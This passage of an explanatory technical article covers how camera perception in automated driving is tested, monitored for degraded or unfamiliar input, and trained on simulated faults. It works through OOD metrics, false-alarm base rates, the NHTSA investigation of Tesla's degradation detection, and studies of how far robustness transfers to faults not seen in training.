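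Generative models can start from real recordings instead. In AutoMT, an image-editing model adds an object such as a pedestrian to one frame, or changes the weather. VISTA, a world model trained on driving videos to predict how a scene will continue, then turns the edited frame into a short video that fits the car's speed. Liang and colleagues used AutoMT to test 46 kinds of change, such as a school bus with flashing lights, a crash on the road and a dust storm, while a comparison method with hand-written relations had nine.

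### A fault in the network or in the generator

When a network fails on a generated scene, the cause may be a real weakness in the network, a generated image that no camera would record, or a wrong expected answer. AutoMT provides evidence on all three, because Liang and colleagues checked the generated scenes both automatically and with people.

The automatic checks tested whether the road type had stayed the same, whether the relation made sense and whether the requested change was visible. Only 41% of the German cases and 48% of the Californian ones passed all three. Most rejected cases failed because the change did not appear properly. Hand-written relations did little better overall, with pass rates of 50% and 39%, so the image-editing software was the main obstacle. AI models performed these checks and may have made mistakes.

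Liang and colleagues then showed 118 of the accepted cases to 15 licensed drivers, who rated 64.5% of the cases favourably for realism. One complaint was that the editing model had removed trees to make room for pedestrians. Another was that a video looked blurred and unnaturally smooth, which the researchers attribute to VISTA. A third was that pedestrians rarely appear in the place shown. This last objection is weak because the test is meant to cover rare situations, and it shows that people may confuse an unusual scene with an unrealistic one.

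The drivers also judged whether the networks' driving was reasonable, and they agreed with AutoMT in 66% of cases. They accepted the driving in about a third of the cases that AutoMT had counted as violations. In one of these, a car kept its speed in snow, which broke the relation but seemed safe enough to the drivers. They also objected to the driving in some cases that AutoMT had passed. In one, a car slowed down for a red light, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers often disagreed with each other, so their opinions are not a reliable standard.

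DeepTest's false-alarm rate was much lower, at about 2%, but its researchers judged their own results and allowed large steering errors before reporting a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues were more cautious about generated images and excluded two kinds of generative model from their experiments, one that worked only on images similar to its training data and one that exaggerated colours and textures.

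The method for vehicles that share sensor data has a different safeguard, which requires at least one vehicle's own detector to find each inserted or moved object. This removes badly generated objects, but it would also remove a realistic object that every detector misses, which is the kind of failure the tester is looking for.

A control test can separate the two causes more cleanly. The tester passes the original scene through the generator without adding anything, then runs the network on the result. Suppose a network fails on 2% of the original scenes, 12% of the regenerated ones and 30% of those with an added pedestrian. The generator alone then adds about 10 percentage points to the failure rate, and the pedestrian may add up to 18 more. Some of those 18 may still come from a badly drawn figure, so the tester would have to stage a few of the scenes with a real camera and a dummy to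 confirm the failures.

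## Can the system tell that its input is faulty or unfamiliar?

A driving system can detect some faulty or unfamiliar inputs, but it needs a separate check, called a run-time monitor, because a perception network's own confidence often stays high when its output is wrong. Simple monitors reliably detect a missing or frozen image. Dirt, glare and unfamiliar objects are harder to detect, and when a fault is very rare, most of a monitor's warnings are false. The US road safety regulator is investigating Tesla's monitor after nine crashes in poor visibility in which warnings came late or not at all.

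### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A network that classifies objects gives each class k a raw score z, then usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

These probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose a network has learned only the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a bear walks onto the road. If the raw scores are 1, 3 and 0, softmax gives 11% for car, 84% for pedestrian and 4% for cyclist. Raw scores of −9, −7 and −10 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. Such low scores may mean that the network detected almost no evidence for any class, but softmax discards that information. A fourth class for background would let the network assign the bear to none of the other three, but a bear classified as background gets no box.

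Training also raises confidence. For a single example, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99, so a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by spreading the raw scores further apart. Willers and colleagues list the resulting overconfidence as a safety concern. Developers can reduce it with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the bear's probability of being a pedestrian falls from 84% to 63%. But developers usually choose T using ordinary validation images, so it may not work well for unfamiliar objects such as the bear.

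Confidence can even grow as an input becomes less familiar. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that such networks can give arbitrarily high probabilities far from their training data. The reason is that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. If every value in an input is multiplied by a growing factor t, there comes a point after which no unit switches on or off, and each raw score then follows a straight line. Suppose the pedestrian score rises by 0.3 per unit of t and the car score by 0.1. Ignoring constants and other classes, the probability of a pedestrian is

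p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2t))

This is 73% at t = 5, 98% at t = 20 and 99.995% at t = 50, although the input resembles the training data less and less.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera cannot produce such extreme inputs. The proof therefore means only that nothing in the design makes confidence fall for strange images, not that confidence rises for every one. In Prabhakar and colleagues' dashboard experiment, a detector was more confident about a car seen through cracked glass than about the same car without the crack.

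### Checks on the signal

The simplest monitors ignore what an image shows and check only whether the camera is delivering plausible data:

| Fault | Check | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing frame | No image arrives within a time limit | A short delay in the car's data network |
| Late frame | The capture time is too far in the past | Clocks that disagree |
| Frozen frame | Two successive frames are identical | Very few, because sensor noise changes real images |
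| Black or white frame | Average brightness is close to its minimum or maximum | An unlit garage, or the sun straight ahead |
| Dead pixel | A pixel keeps its value while its neighbours change | A long stop in front of a very dark object |

These checks are fast and need no training data, but they miss some faults. If a crashed camera driver repeats its last frame with a new time stamp, the capture-time check passes, and only comparing pixels between frames reveals the fault. None of the checks in the table detects a cracked lens.

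### Networks that detect dirt and blockage

Developers can detect dirt, water or ice on a lens by training a second network on images from dirty cameras. This network may divide the image into tiles and estimate the probability that the view in each tile is blocked. Breitenstein and colleagues count dirt and leaves on a windscreen among the corner cases that should be easiest to detect. Such images are also easy to collect, since developers can smear mud on a lens themselves.

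Movement can help the system detect mud on the lens, because the scene shifts across the image as the car drives but the mud stays in the same place. A single frame is more ambiguous, since a plain wall close to the car can look much like a covered lens.

A blockage detector, like any other network, depends on its training examples, so one trained on mud and raindrops may miss a crack. It also has to distinguish harmless dirt from dirt that affects perception. In Augustine and colleagues' tests, shadows up to 10 pixels wide had no noticeable effect on detection, so a warning for every speck of dust would be pointless. Washing the lens does not help in fog or low sun, and the car has to slow down or hand control to the driver instead. The monitor therefore needs to identify the cause of a poor image as well as detect it.

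### Scores for unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection does not need examples of each fault. It gives every input a score for how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm above a threshold. A simple score uses only the network's output:

S = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

For the bear, S is 1 − 0.84, or 0.16. An ordinary car in the distance could easily get the same score.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, calculate this score for every pixel, using a network that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The probability of class k at a pixel is

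P(k) = Σ_q C(q, k) × M(q)

where C(q, k) is the probability that region q belongs to class k, and M(q) measures from 0 to 1 how strongly region q covers the pixel. The values of M do not have to sum to 1. If one region covers the bear's pixels with a strength of 0.1 and the others do not cover them at all, no class can exceed 0.1 and S is at least 0.9. This design avoids part of the softmax problem, because a pixel can belong to nothing.

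Other scores use a network's internal features, as Schmidt and colleagues did to identify corner cases. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class:

D(h) = min_c √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Here h is the new input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, and cars average 4 on one and 10 on the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A car with values 4.5 and 11 is half a standard deviation from each average, so D = √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.7. An object with values 7 and 14 is three standard deviations away on the first feature and two on the second, so D = √(9 + 4), or 3.6. If no other class is closer, a threshold of 3 would flag it.

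Feature scores can detect an unfamiliar input even when softmax confidently assigns it to a class. But the network learned its features to tell known classes apart, so they may not capture what makes a bear unusual. Harmless changes, such as a new style of street lamp, may also raise the score.

Breitenstein and colleagues describe further methods that compare the camera image with a reconstruction. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. If the autoencoder has trained only on normal driving, it should rebuild a car better than a bear, so a large error signals something unusual. A related method generates a street image from the perception network's labels. If the network has labelled the bear as road, the generated image shows road where the bear was, and comparing it with the camera image reveals the mistake. Mu and colleagues write that leading methods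 have moved away from reconstruction because it takes too much computation.

### Disagreement between sensors or over time

A monitor can also compare sources of information that should agree. Some methods that Breitenstein and colleagues survey predict the next video frame from earlier ones and compare it with the actual frame. This suits events that develop over time, such as a person suddenly stepping into the road. Checking the detector against a tracker takes less computation. If the tracker has followed a car 40 metres ahead for several seconds and the detector's box vanishes, either the car has moved out of view or the detector has missed it.

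The system can compare different sensors in the same way. When glare washes out the camera image, radar may still detect a vehicle ahead, and the mismatch can trigger an alarm even if the camera network classifies the road as clear with high confidence. A car without radar or LiDAR can't make this comparison, which is another argument against camera-only driving. It can still compare cameras whose views overlap.

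Disagreement between two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, and if fog hides the same car from both, they will not disagree about it. Comparing detections over time also fails to reveal the error if the camera never detected the car ahead, because the tracker has no earlier detection of it to compare against.

### How researchers score a monitor

Every threshold is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. To compare monitors, researchers often fix the detection rate at 95% and measure the share of normal samples that the monitor flags. This is the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), and lower is better. They also calculate AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, for pixels instead of boxes. A third measure, AuROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

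AuROC can make a weak monitor look good when abnormal pixels are scarce. In results that Mu and colleagues compiled for a test with small obstacles on the road, a method called SML has an AuROC of 97% but an AP of only 37%. When its threshold is set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it also flags 14.5% of the normal pixels (its FPR95), and these false alarms far outnumber the obstacle pixels.

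The same FPR95 can therefore mean very different things. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark for unfamiliar road objects, has two parts. In the anomaly track, unusual objects fill about 14% of all pixels and normal content 82%. In the obstacle track, which scores only the road surface, obstacles fill 0.12% and normal road 39%. An FPR95 of about 12% gives the following precision in each:

anomaly track: (0.95 × 14) / (0.95 × 14 + 0.12 × 82) ≈ 57%

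obstacle track: (0.95 × 0.12) / (0.95 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 39) ≈ 2%

In the obstacle track, about 98% of the flagged pixels would be ordinary road.

None of these measures includes warning time, the interval between an alarm and the moment when it is too late to act. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second. If the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 56 metres before braking begins and another 55 metres before it stops. An alarm about an obstacle ahead must therefore come at least four seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. A monitor that recognises glare in 95% of frames may still warn too late if the 5% it misses are the first frames after the car turns into the sun.

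### Tests with unfamiliar road objects

Fishyscapes, an older benchmark than SegmentMeIfYouCan, also has two parts. Its Static set contains artificially inserted objects, while Lost & Found consists of photographs of real obstacles, most of them small. RoadAnomaly is a separate set of photographs. Mu and colleagues compare their method, LARAD, with earlier ones on all of these. Each cell in the table gives AP, followed by FPR95:

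| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49% / 40.8% | 5% / 12.7% | 45% / 44.6% | – |
| RbA (2023) | 91% / 11.6% | 92% / 0.5% | 85% / 6.9% | 71% / 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 96% / 2.0% | 93% / 0.2% | 89% / 7.4% | 75% / 2.7% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 92% / 4.9% | 95% / 0.07% | 90% / 7.5% | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 69% / 54.3% | 89% / 0.3% | 96% / 4.3% | 94% / 0.5% |
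| LARAD (2026) | 97% / 2.5% | 91% / 0.07% | 94% / 4.0% | 78% / 11.6% |

Methods have improved greatly since 2022, especially at detecting obstacles on the road, but the best method depends on the test. PixOOD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly and Lost & Found, yet in the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan it wrongly flags more than half of all normal pixels when set to detect 95% of anomalous ones. LARAD is strong in that track but weaker on Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD is less sensitive to very small, isolated objects because it relies on the layout of the scene.

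On Lost & Found, LARAD has a higher AP than RbA but a worse (higher) FPR95, so one measure is not enough to compare them. AP can be high if a method ranks most obstacle pixels above the road, whereas FPR95 depends on the last few obstacle pixels needed to reach 95% detection. A developer who must not miss any obstacle might therefore prefer RbA.

Mu and colleagues designed LARAD to correct what they call texture bias. Researchers often create training images by pasting animals or furniture into street scenes. A network trained on these images can learn to flag unusual surfaces without learning what belongs on a road. It may then ignore a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane, since both look familiar. Mu and colleagues instead moved objects already in the Cityscapes street images onto the road. People then removed implausible results, such as floating objects, leaving more than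 6,000 training images.

Other recent methods use networks trained on pairs of images and text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds this knowledge to the earlier method Mask2Anomaly and raises its AP on Lost & Found from 46% to 69.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining and reaches 75% on the same set using text prompts for unfamiliar objects. These prompts bring back some of the old difficulty, because somebody has to think of suitable words.

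Methods used in a car must run quickly. Some methods remove false alarms by passing suspicious regions to a second, much larger network, but this takes time. Mu and colleagues consider this impractical in a vehicle and add only a small branch to the original network.

Even an FPR95 of 0.07% leaves about 550 wrongly flagged pixels in an image of two million pixels, of which 39% show normal road. If these pixels were scattered over the road, they would be easy to filter out, but in one clump they could look like a small obstacle. The pixel scores do not distinguish between these cases. The benchmarks also do not measure how well a method detects damaged cameras, because they test the detection of unusual objects in the scene.

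### When most warnings are false

Suppose that a fault is present in one frame per million, and that a monitor detects 99% of faulty frames and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In 100 million frames there are:

- 100 faulty frames, of which the monitor flags 99
- 99,999,900 normal frames, of which it flags 999,999

Only 99 of the 1,000,098 warnings are genuine, or about one in 10,000. At ten frames per second, the car would receive a false warning every ten seconds on average. For half of the warnings to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in a million.

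This base-rate problem is much milder for common conditions. If glare affects one frame in 100, half of the same monitor's warnings are correct. It correctly flags 99% of the 1% of frames with glare and wrongly flags 1% of the 99% without it, and each group makes up 0.99% of all frames.

Developers can increase the share of warnings that are genuine by combining evidence from two monitors. If two monitors with the same performance make their mistakes independently and the system reacts only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 0.01% of normal frames. About one warning in 100 is then genuine, and the pair still detects 98% of faulty frames. However, two monitors that use the same camera image are unlikely to make mistakes so independently.

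Waiting for several alarms in a row also reduces false alarms, but these tend to persist from frame to frame, as missed detections do. If a frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or 0.4%. At ten frames per second, the wait takes one second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres.

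How the faulty frames are spread also matters. One faulty frame per million could mean that every camera glitches briefly now and then, or that one car in a million has a permanently cracked lens. In the second case, a monitor can collect evidence over a whole journey. It would flag 99% of frames in the damaged car and about 1% in the others, and the difference would be obvious after a few minutes.

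How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Washing a clean lens does almost no harm, while an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. Warnings to a driver fall in between, since a driver who receives too many may stop taking them seriously. Breitenstein and colleagues point out that developers can also use the same detectors in the laboratory to select training data, where a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

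### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 Teslas on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged after entering areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

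NHTSA closed this phase on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The number of vehicles rose to an estimated 3,203,754, partly because newer model years were added. In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to react properly to poor visibility, but in 2026 it was more specifically the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

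NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one death and one injury, although its table also lists two "injury incidents". In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

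Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars, and it had concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one. It also planned to analyse six other recent incidents that might be related.

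Tesla says publicly that its cameras cope with these conditions. When an analyst asked about glare, fog and dust on a call in April 2025, Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said that Tesla bypasses the image signal processor and uses the sensor's direct photon counts, because the processing makes images look washed out. He also said that the system sees in fog as well as people do, and probably slightly better. Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

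Musk's explanation is plausible for part of the problem. An image signal processor compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one and can lose detail that the raw readings still contain. But a pixel that has filled with charge cannot record more light, with or without the processor. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so bypassing the processor cannot restore what they have hidden. Even with better images, the system would still need a monitor that recognises when the view is too poor.

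On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of what an engineer would need to judge the monitor:

- the number of correct detections, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the monitor, along with their thresholds
- how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust
- the time from when an obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from detection until the driver receives an alert
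- the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all
- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

NHTSA also asks about updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they led the system to miss more real hazards. Every threshold involves this tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards. NHTSA adds in the letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions exceeded what FSD could handle.

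Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it will show that radar detects hazards that cameras miss.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are not enough to show how often the monitor fails. That would require knowing how many times FSD met such conditions and how many times it warned the driver in time. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crash rates, but not separately for glare or fog.

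Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

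## Does training on simulated faults make a network robust?

Training on simulated faults makes a network more robust to those faults and often to others that change the image in a similar way, but it may help little against different ones. In tests published in 2026, training a driving network on blurred and darkened images raised its score under blur from 86.6 to 89.7 out of 100. Under motion blur, which the training did not include, the score rose from 88.2 to 89.8. In simulated rain, it stayed at 88.9. Developers who test a network only on the faults it trained on cannot tell whether the improvement extends to other faults.

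### Adding faults to the training set

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. Houben and colleagues list flips, crops, rotations and changes of lighting among its simplest forms. Camera faults fit the same procedure:

1. The developer chooses a list of faults and a range of severities for each.
2. During training, a program takes a clean image and either leaves it unchanged or draws a fault and a severity at random.
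3. The program adds the fault and keeps the existing annotations.
4. The network processes the image, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters as usual.

The training loss then becomes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − a) × clean loss + a × Σ wₖ × loss on fault k

Here a is the share of altered images, and wₖ is the share of fault k among them. Modality dropout is the special case in which the fault removes all data from one sensor.

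*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a program of this kind with eight camera faults and five LiDAR faults. Along with the altered input, the program supplies a map that rates the damage to each pixel from 0 to 1, which the network can use to learn which parts of its input are unreliable. The paper does not present the thirteen faults as a complete model of real sensor failures.

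A very weak simulated fault teaches the network almost nothing, while a very strong one can destroy the information that the annotation refers to. If a program brightens a picture of a stop sign until it is almost white, the network can only learn to guess. A detector trained on pedestrians hidden behind solid dirt may similarly learn to report people without evidence. Agnihotri and colleagues tested at the middle of five severities because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.

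Training on altered images can also lower accuracy on clean ones, because the altered images take up part of the training and the network has a limited number of parameters. Whether it does depends on the mix of faults and how long the network is trained.

### Traffic signs and 13 camera faults

Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues at the University of Florence tested fault training on networks that sort traffic signs into eight or nine categories (*Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, 2023). They simulated 13 faults from Ceccarelli and Secci's list in 103 configurations. The fault-trained networks learned from the clean images and all 103 altered versions. The ordinary networks learned from clean images alone, with the usual shifts and changes of scale.

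Training on simulated faults helped with every fault tested. On the Italian dataset, the network MobileNetV2 classified only 74% of signs correctly with the worst dirt image. Adding just the dirt images to its training raised this to 96%. With simulated noise, one network trained without faults did no better than guessing on German signs, while the fault-trained networks stayed above 90% at the same noise level. Ice remained difficult because it sometimes covered much of the sign. The best fault-trained network for the Italian signs scored 89.4% with the worst ice image.

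The networks also made fewer mistakes on clean images:

| Dataset | Clean test images | Errors after ordinary training | Errors after fault training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 12,570 | 82 | 0 |
| Italian signs (DITS) | 1,159 | 46 | 9 |
| Belgian signs (BelgiumTSC) | 2,505 | 7 | 3 |

Longer training may explain part of this result. Every network went through its training set ten times, but the fault-trained networks had 104 times as many images and so made about 104 times as many parameter updates. When Atif and colleagues added one fault at a time, cracks and dirt produced large gains of 3.2 and 3.0 percentage points on clean images. These two faults also have the most configurations, 15 and 36, so they lengthened the training the most. A fair comparison would give the ordinary networks the same number of updates.

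Of the altered images, 35% simulate dirt and about 1% simulate a missing Bayer filter. These proportions do not reflect how common the faults are.

### Several frames instead of one

A car normally sees a sign in many successive frames. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) used these repeated views to tolerate the same 13 faults without training on faults. A network classified each of three successive frames separately, producing a probability for every category, and a second, simpler classifier combined the three sets of probabilities into one answer. This group of frames is called a sliding window because it moves forward as new frames arrive.

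With clean images, the best single-frame networks scored between 96.0% and 99.7% on the three datasets, and sliding windows scored 100% on all three. The researchers then added a fault to every frame. On the German signs, sliding windows still scored 100% with blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt and missing demosaicing. Sliding windows did not significantly improve results with broken lenses, ice, noise or extreme brightness.

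Several frames help when the errors differ between them. Suppose that a fault causes an error in 10% of frames and that a majority of three frames decides. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases

If the fault causes the same error in all three frames, the majority vote is still wrong in 10% of cases. The extra frames add no information when a permanent crack hides the middle of a sign in every frame, or when a shutter defect turns every frame white.

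Dirt and dead pixels are usually permanent too, so permanence alone does not explain the results. They probably left enough of the sign visible for the network to classify it correctly in at least one frame. A real crack may also do less harm than the simulated one. The researchers laid the crack over pictures of the signs themselves, so it probably covered much the same part of the sign each time. On the road, the sign moves across the image and grows as the car approaches, so it may emerge from behind a small crack.

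The three frames in the Belgian data come from different cameras at the same moment, so this test measures something else. It adds the same fault to all three cameras, which is harsher than most real failures, where only one camera breaks.

Atif and colleagues also used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. AlexNet, often the most robust network in the sliding-window study, relied on strong features spread over the sign. InceptionV3 relied mainly on one area, which a scratch could cover. In the later study, however, Atif and colleagues linked the robustness of fault-trained networks to their reliance on a few strong features instead of many weak ones from different parts of the image. Both explanations are based on only a handful of pictures, so neither is well established.

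### Early evidence on transfer

Developers cannot simulate every fault, so the value of fault training depends largely on transfer, meaning protection against faults not included in the training. Early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount.

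Training on more kinds of image did not solve the problem. The researchers trained one network on every kind of image in the study except those with uniform noise, and another on every kind except those with salt-and-pepper noise. Each network did well on the eight kinds it had trained on but scored 11% to 14% on the noise left out of its training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

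Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to predict when transfer occurs. They described each alteration by the average change it causes in a network's internal features, f. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption c is then

d = minₐ ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

where a runs over samples of the alterations used in training. The formula takes the minimum because a few similar examples can be enough. When the researchers trained a network on a mixture of noise and blur, its error on noisy images stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero. A developer may therefore gain more from adding another kind of fault than from adjusting the exact proportions.

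One study trained networks with 512 combinations of simple image alterations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, error tended to be lower when the training alterations were closer to the corruption (rank correlation above 0.6). Overlaying shifted copies of an image helped against motion blur because the result looks blurred, but changing the colours did not help.

Mintun and colleagues then built a benchmark of ten corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary network would find both benchmarks about equally hard. The table shows the error rates of networks with the same basic design:

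| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment (alterations made by distorting another network) | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian beats ordinary training by only 1.1 percentage points, while AugMix beats it by 5.3. Broad training therefore helped with the new corruptions, though less than the ImageNet-C results suggested.

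In Geirhos and colleagues' tests, training on one kind of noise did not make networks robust to another that looks much like it to people, so how similar two faults look is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other.

### Transfer in driving networks

Recent work on driving shows the same pattern with much larger models. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in which a pre-trained vision-language model processes the camera image and a smaller network turns the result into a four-second path. The planners are scored from 0 to 100 on a measure called PDMS. Collisions and leaving the drivable area lower the score, while progress, safety margin and comfort raise it.

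The researchers trained one planner on clean images and another on equal shares of clean, blurred and half-bright images, with the same number of passes through the data. Both learned to imitate recorded driving, then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries out paths and learns from their scores. The table shows the final PDMS:

| Test images | Clean training | Fault training | Change |
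|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.02 | 91.05 | +0.03 |
| Blur (in training) | 86.60 | 89.65 | +3.05 |
| Half brightness (in training) | 90.60 | 90.78 | +0.18 |
| Motion blur | 88.20 | 89.80 | +1.60 |
| Fog | 88.39 | 89.06 | +0.67 |
| Noise | 89.88 | 90.23 | +0.35 |
| Snow | 85.72 | 86.02 | +0.30 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 89.69 | 89.91 | +0.22 |
| Rain | 88.87 | 88.89 | +0.02 |
| Overexposure | 90.67 | 90.60 | −0.07 |

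Training on simulated faults did not worsen performance on clean images. Most of the improvement on faults not used in training was on motion blur, which is similar to the blur that was used. Fog also softens an image, which may explain why performance on fog improved too, though by less. Changing only the random seed of an evaluation moved the scores of similar planners by up to 0.18 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

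The mix of faults also mattered. In a separate comparison before reinforcement learning, training on blur without darkness lowered performance on clean images by 0.41 points. Training on darkness without blur left the planner vulnerable to both kinds of blur.

Later training can undo some of the benefit. After imitation learning, the fault-trained planner lost an average of 0.38 points under blur and darkness. Reinforcement learning on clean images increased this loss to 0.84 but also raised the clean score by about four points. Developers therefore have to repeat fault tests after each stage of training.

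Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) report much broader transfer in *RESBev*. Their add-on for bird's-eye-view networks predicts the current map features from the previous frame and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction with whatever the damaged images still show. They trained it on fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks, and also tested it on five new disturbances: snow, darkness, crashed cameras, noise and a third adversarial attack. Adding it to BEVFormer raised the average NDS from 34% to 51% for the disturbances used in training and from 28% to 51% for the new ones. On clean images, the score rose from 52% to 53%.

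Most of the new disturbances closely resemble ones in the training set, as crashed cameras resemble lost frames and snow resembles fog, so the test doesn't establish transfer to very different faults. The design may still depend less on the type of fault than ordinary augmentation does, because much of its information comes from earlier frames. In an ablation test with LSS, an older network, the prediction from earlier frames alone achieved an overlap of 26.7% with the true vehicle areas, and adding the damaged frame raised this only to 29.0%. But the prediction cannot include a car that has just entered the scene, so detecting that car still depends on the damaged image.

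### Large pre-trained models and generated data

Pre-training on large and varied image collections can provide robustness without fault training. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a planner with an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model and no fault training scored 89.2 under blur and 89.8 under motion blur. These scores nearly matched those of the fault-trained planner above, which used a two-billion-parameter model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two planners also started from different trained parameters.

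Combining the larger model with fault training worked better still. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned part of the vision-language model itself on clean, blurred and darkened images, which raised the score to 90.9 under both kinds of blur. Fine-tuning the same part on clean images alone made the planner more sensitive to severe blur and darkness, so fine-tuning on ordinary driving can make a robust pre-trained model less robust.

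Greater size and fault training did not protect against every fault. In simulated snow, the best version scored 86.0, no better than the smaller fault-trained planner. Qwen-Drive, a different model with about 4.5 billion parameters, scored 88.7 in snow but did worse than the best version under blur. A developer cannot assume that a model will handle one fault because of its size or its results on another.

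Generated training data could offer more variety than a fixed list of overlays. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) proposes generating data that targets a model's observed weaknesses, including changes of lighting, hidden objects and camera noise, but somebody has to observe a failure first. A generator trained only on images from intact cameras may also never produce a realistic crack. The improvement reported for OpenLongTail's generated videos concerned rare road events, so it is not evidence of protection against sensor faults.

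### Holding out whole fault families

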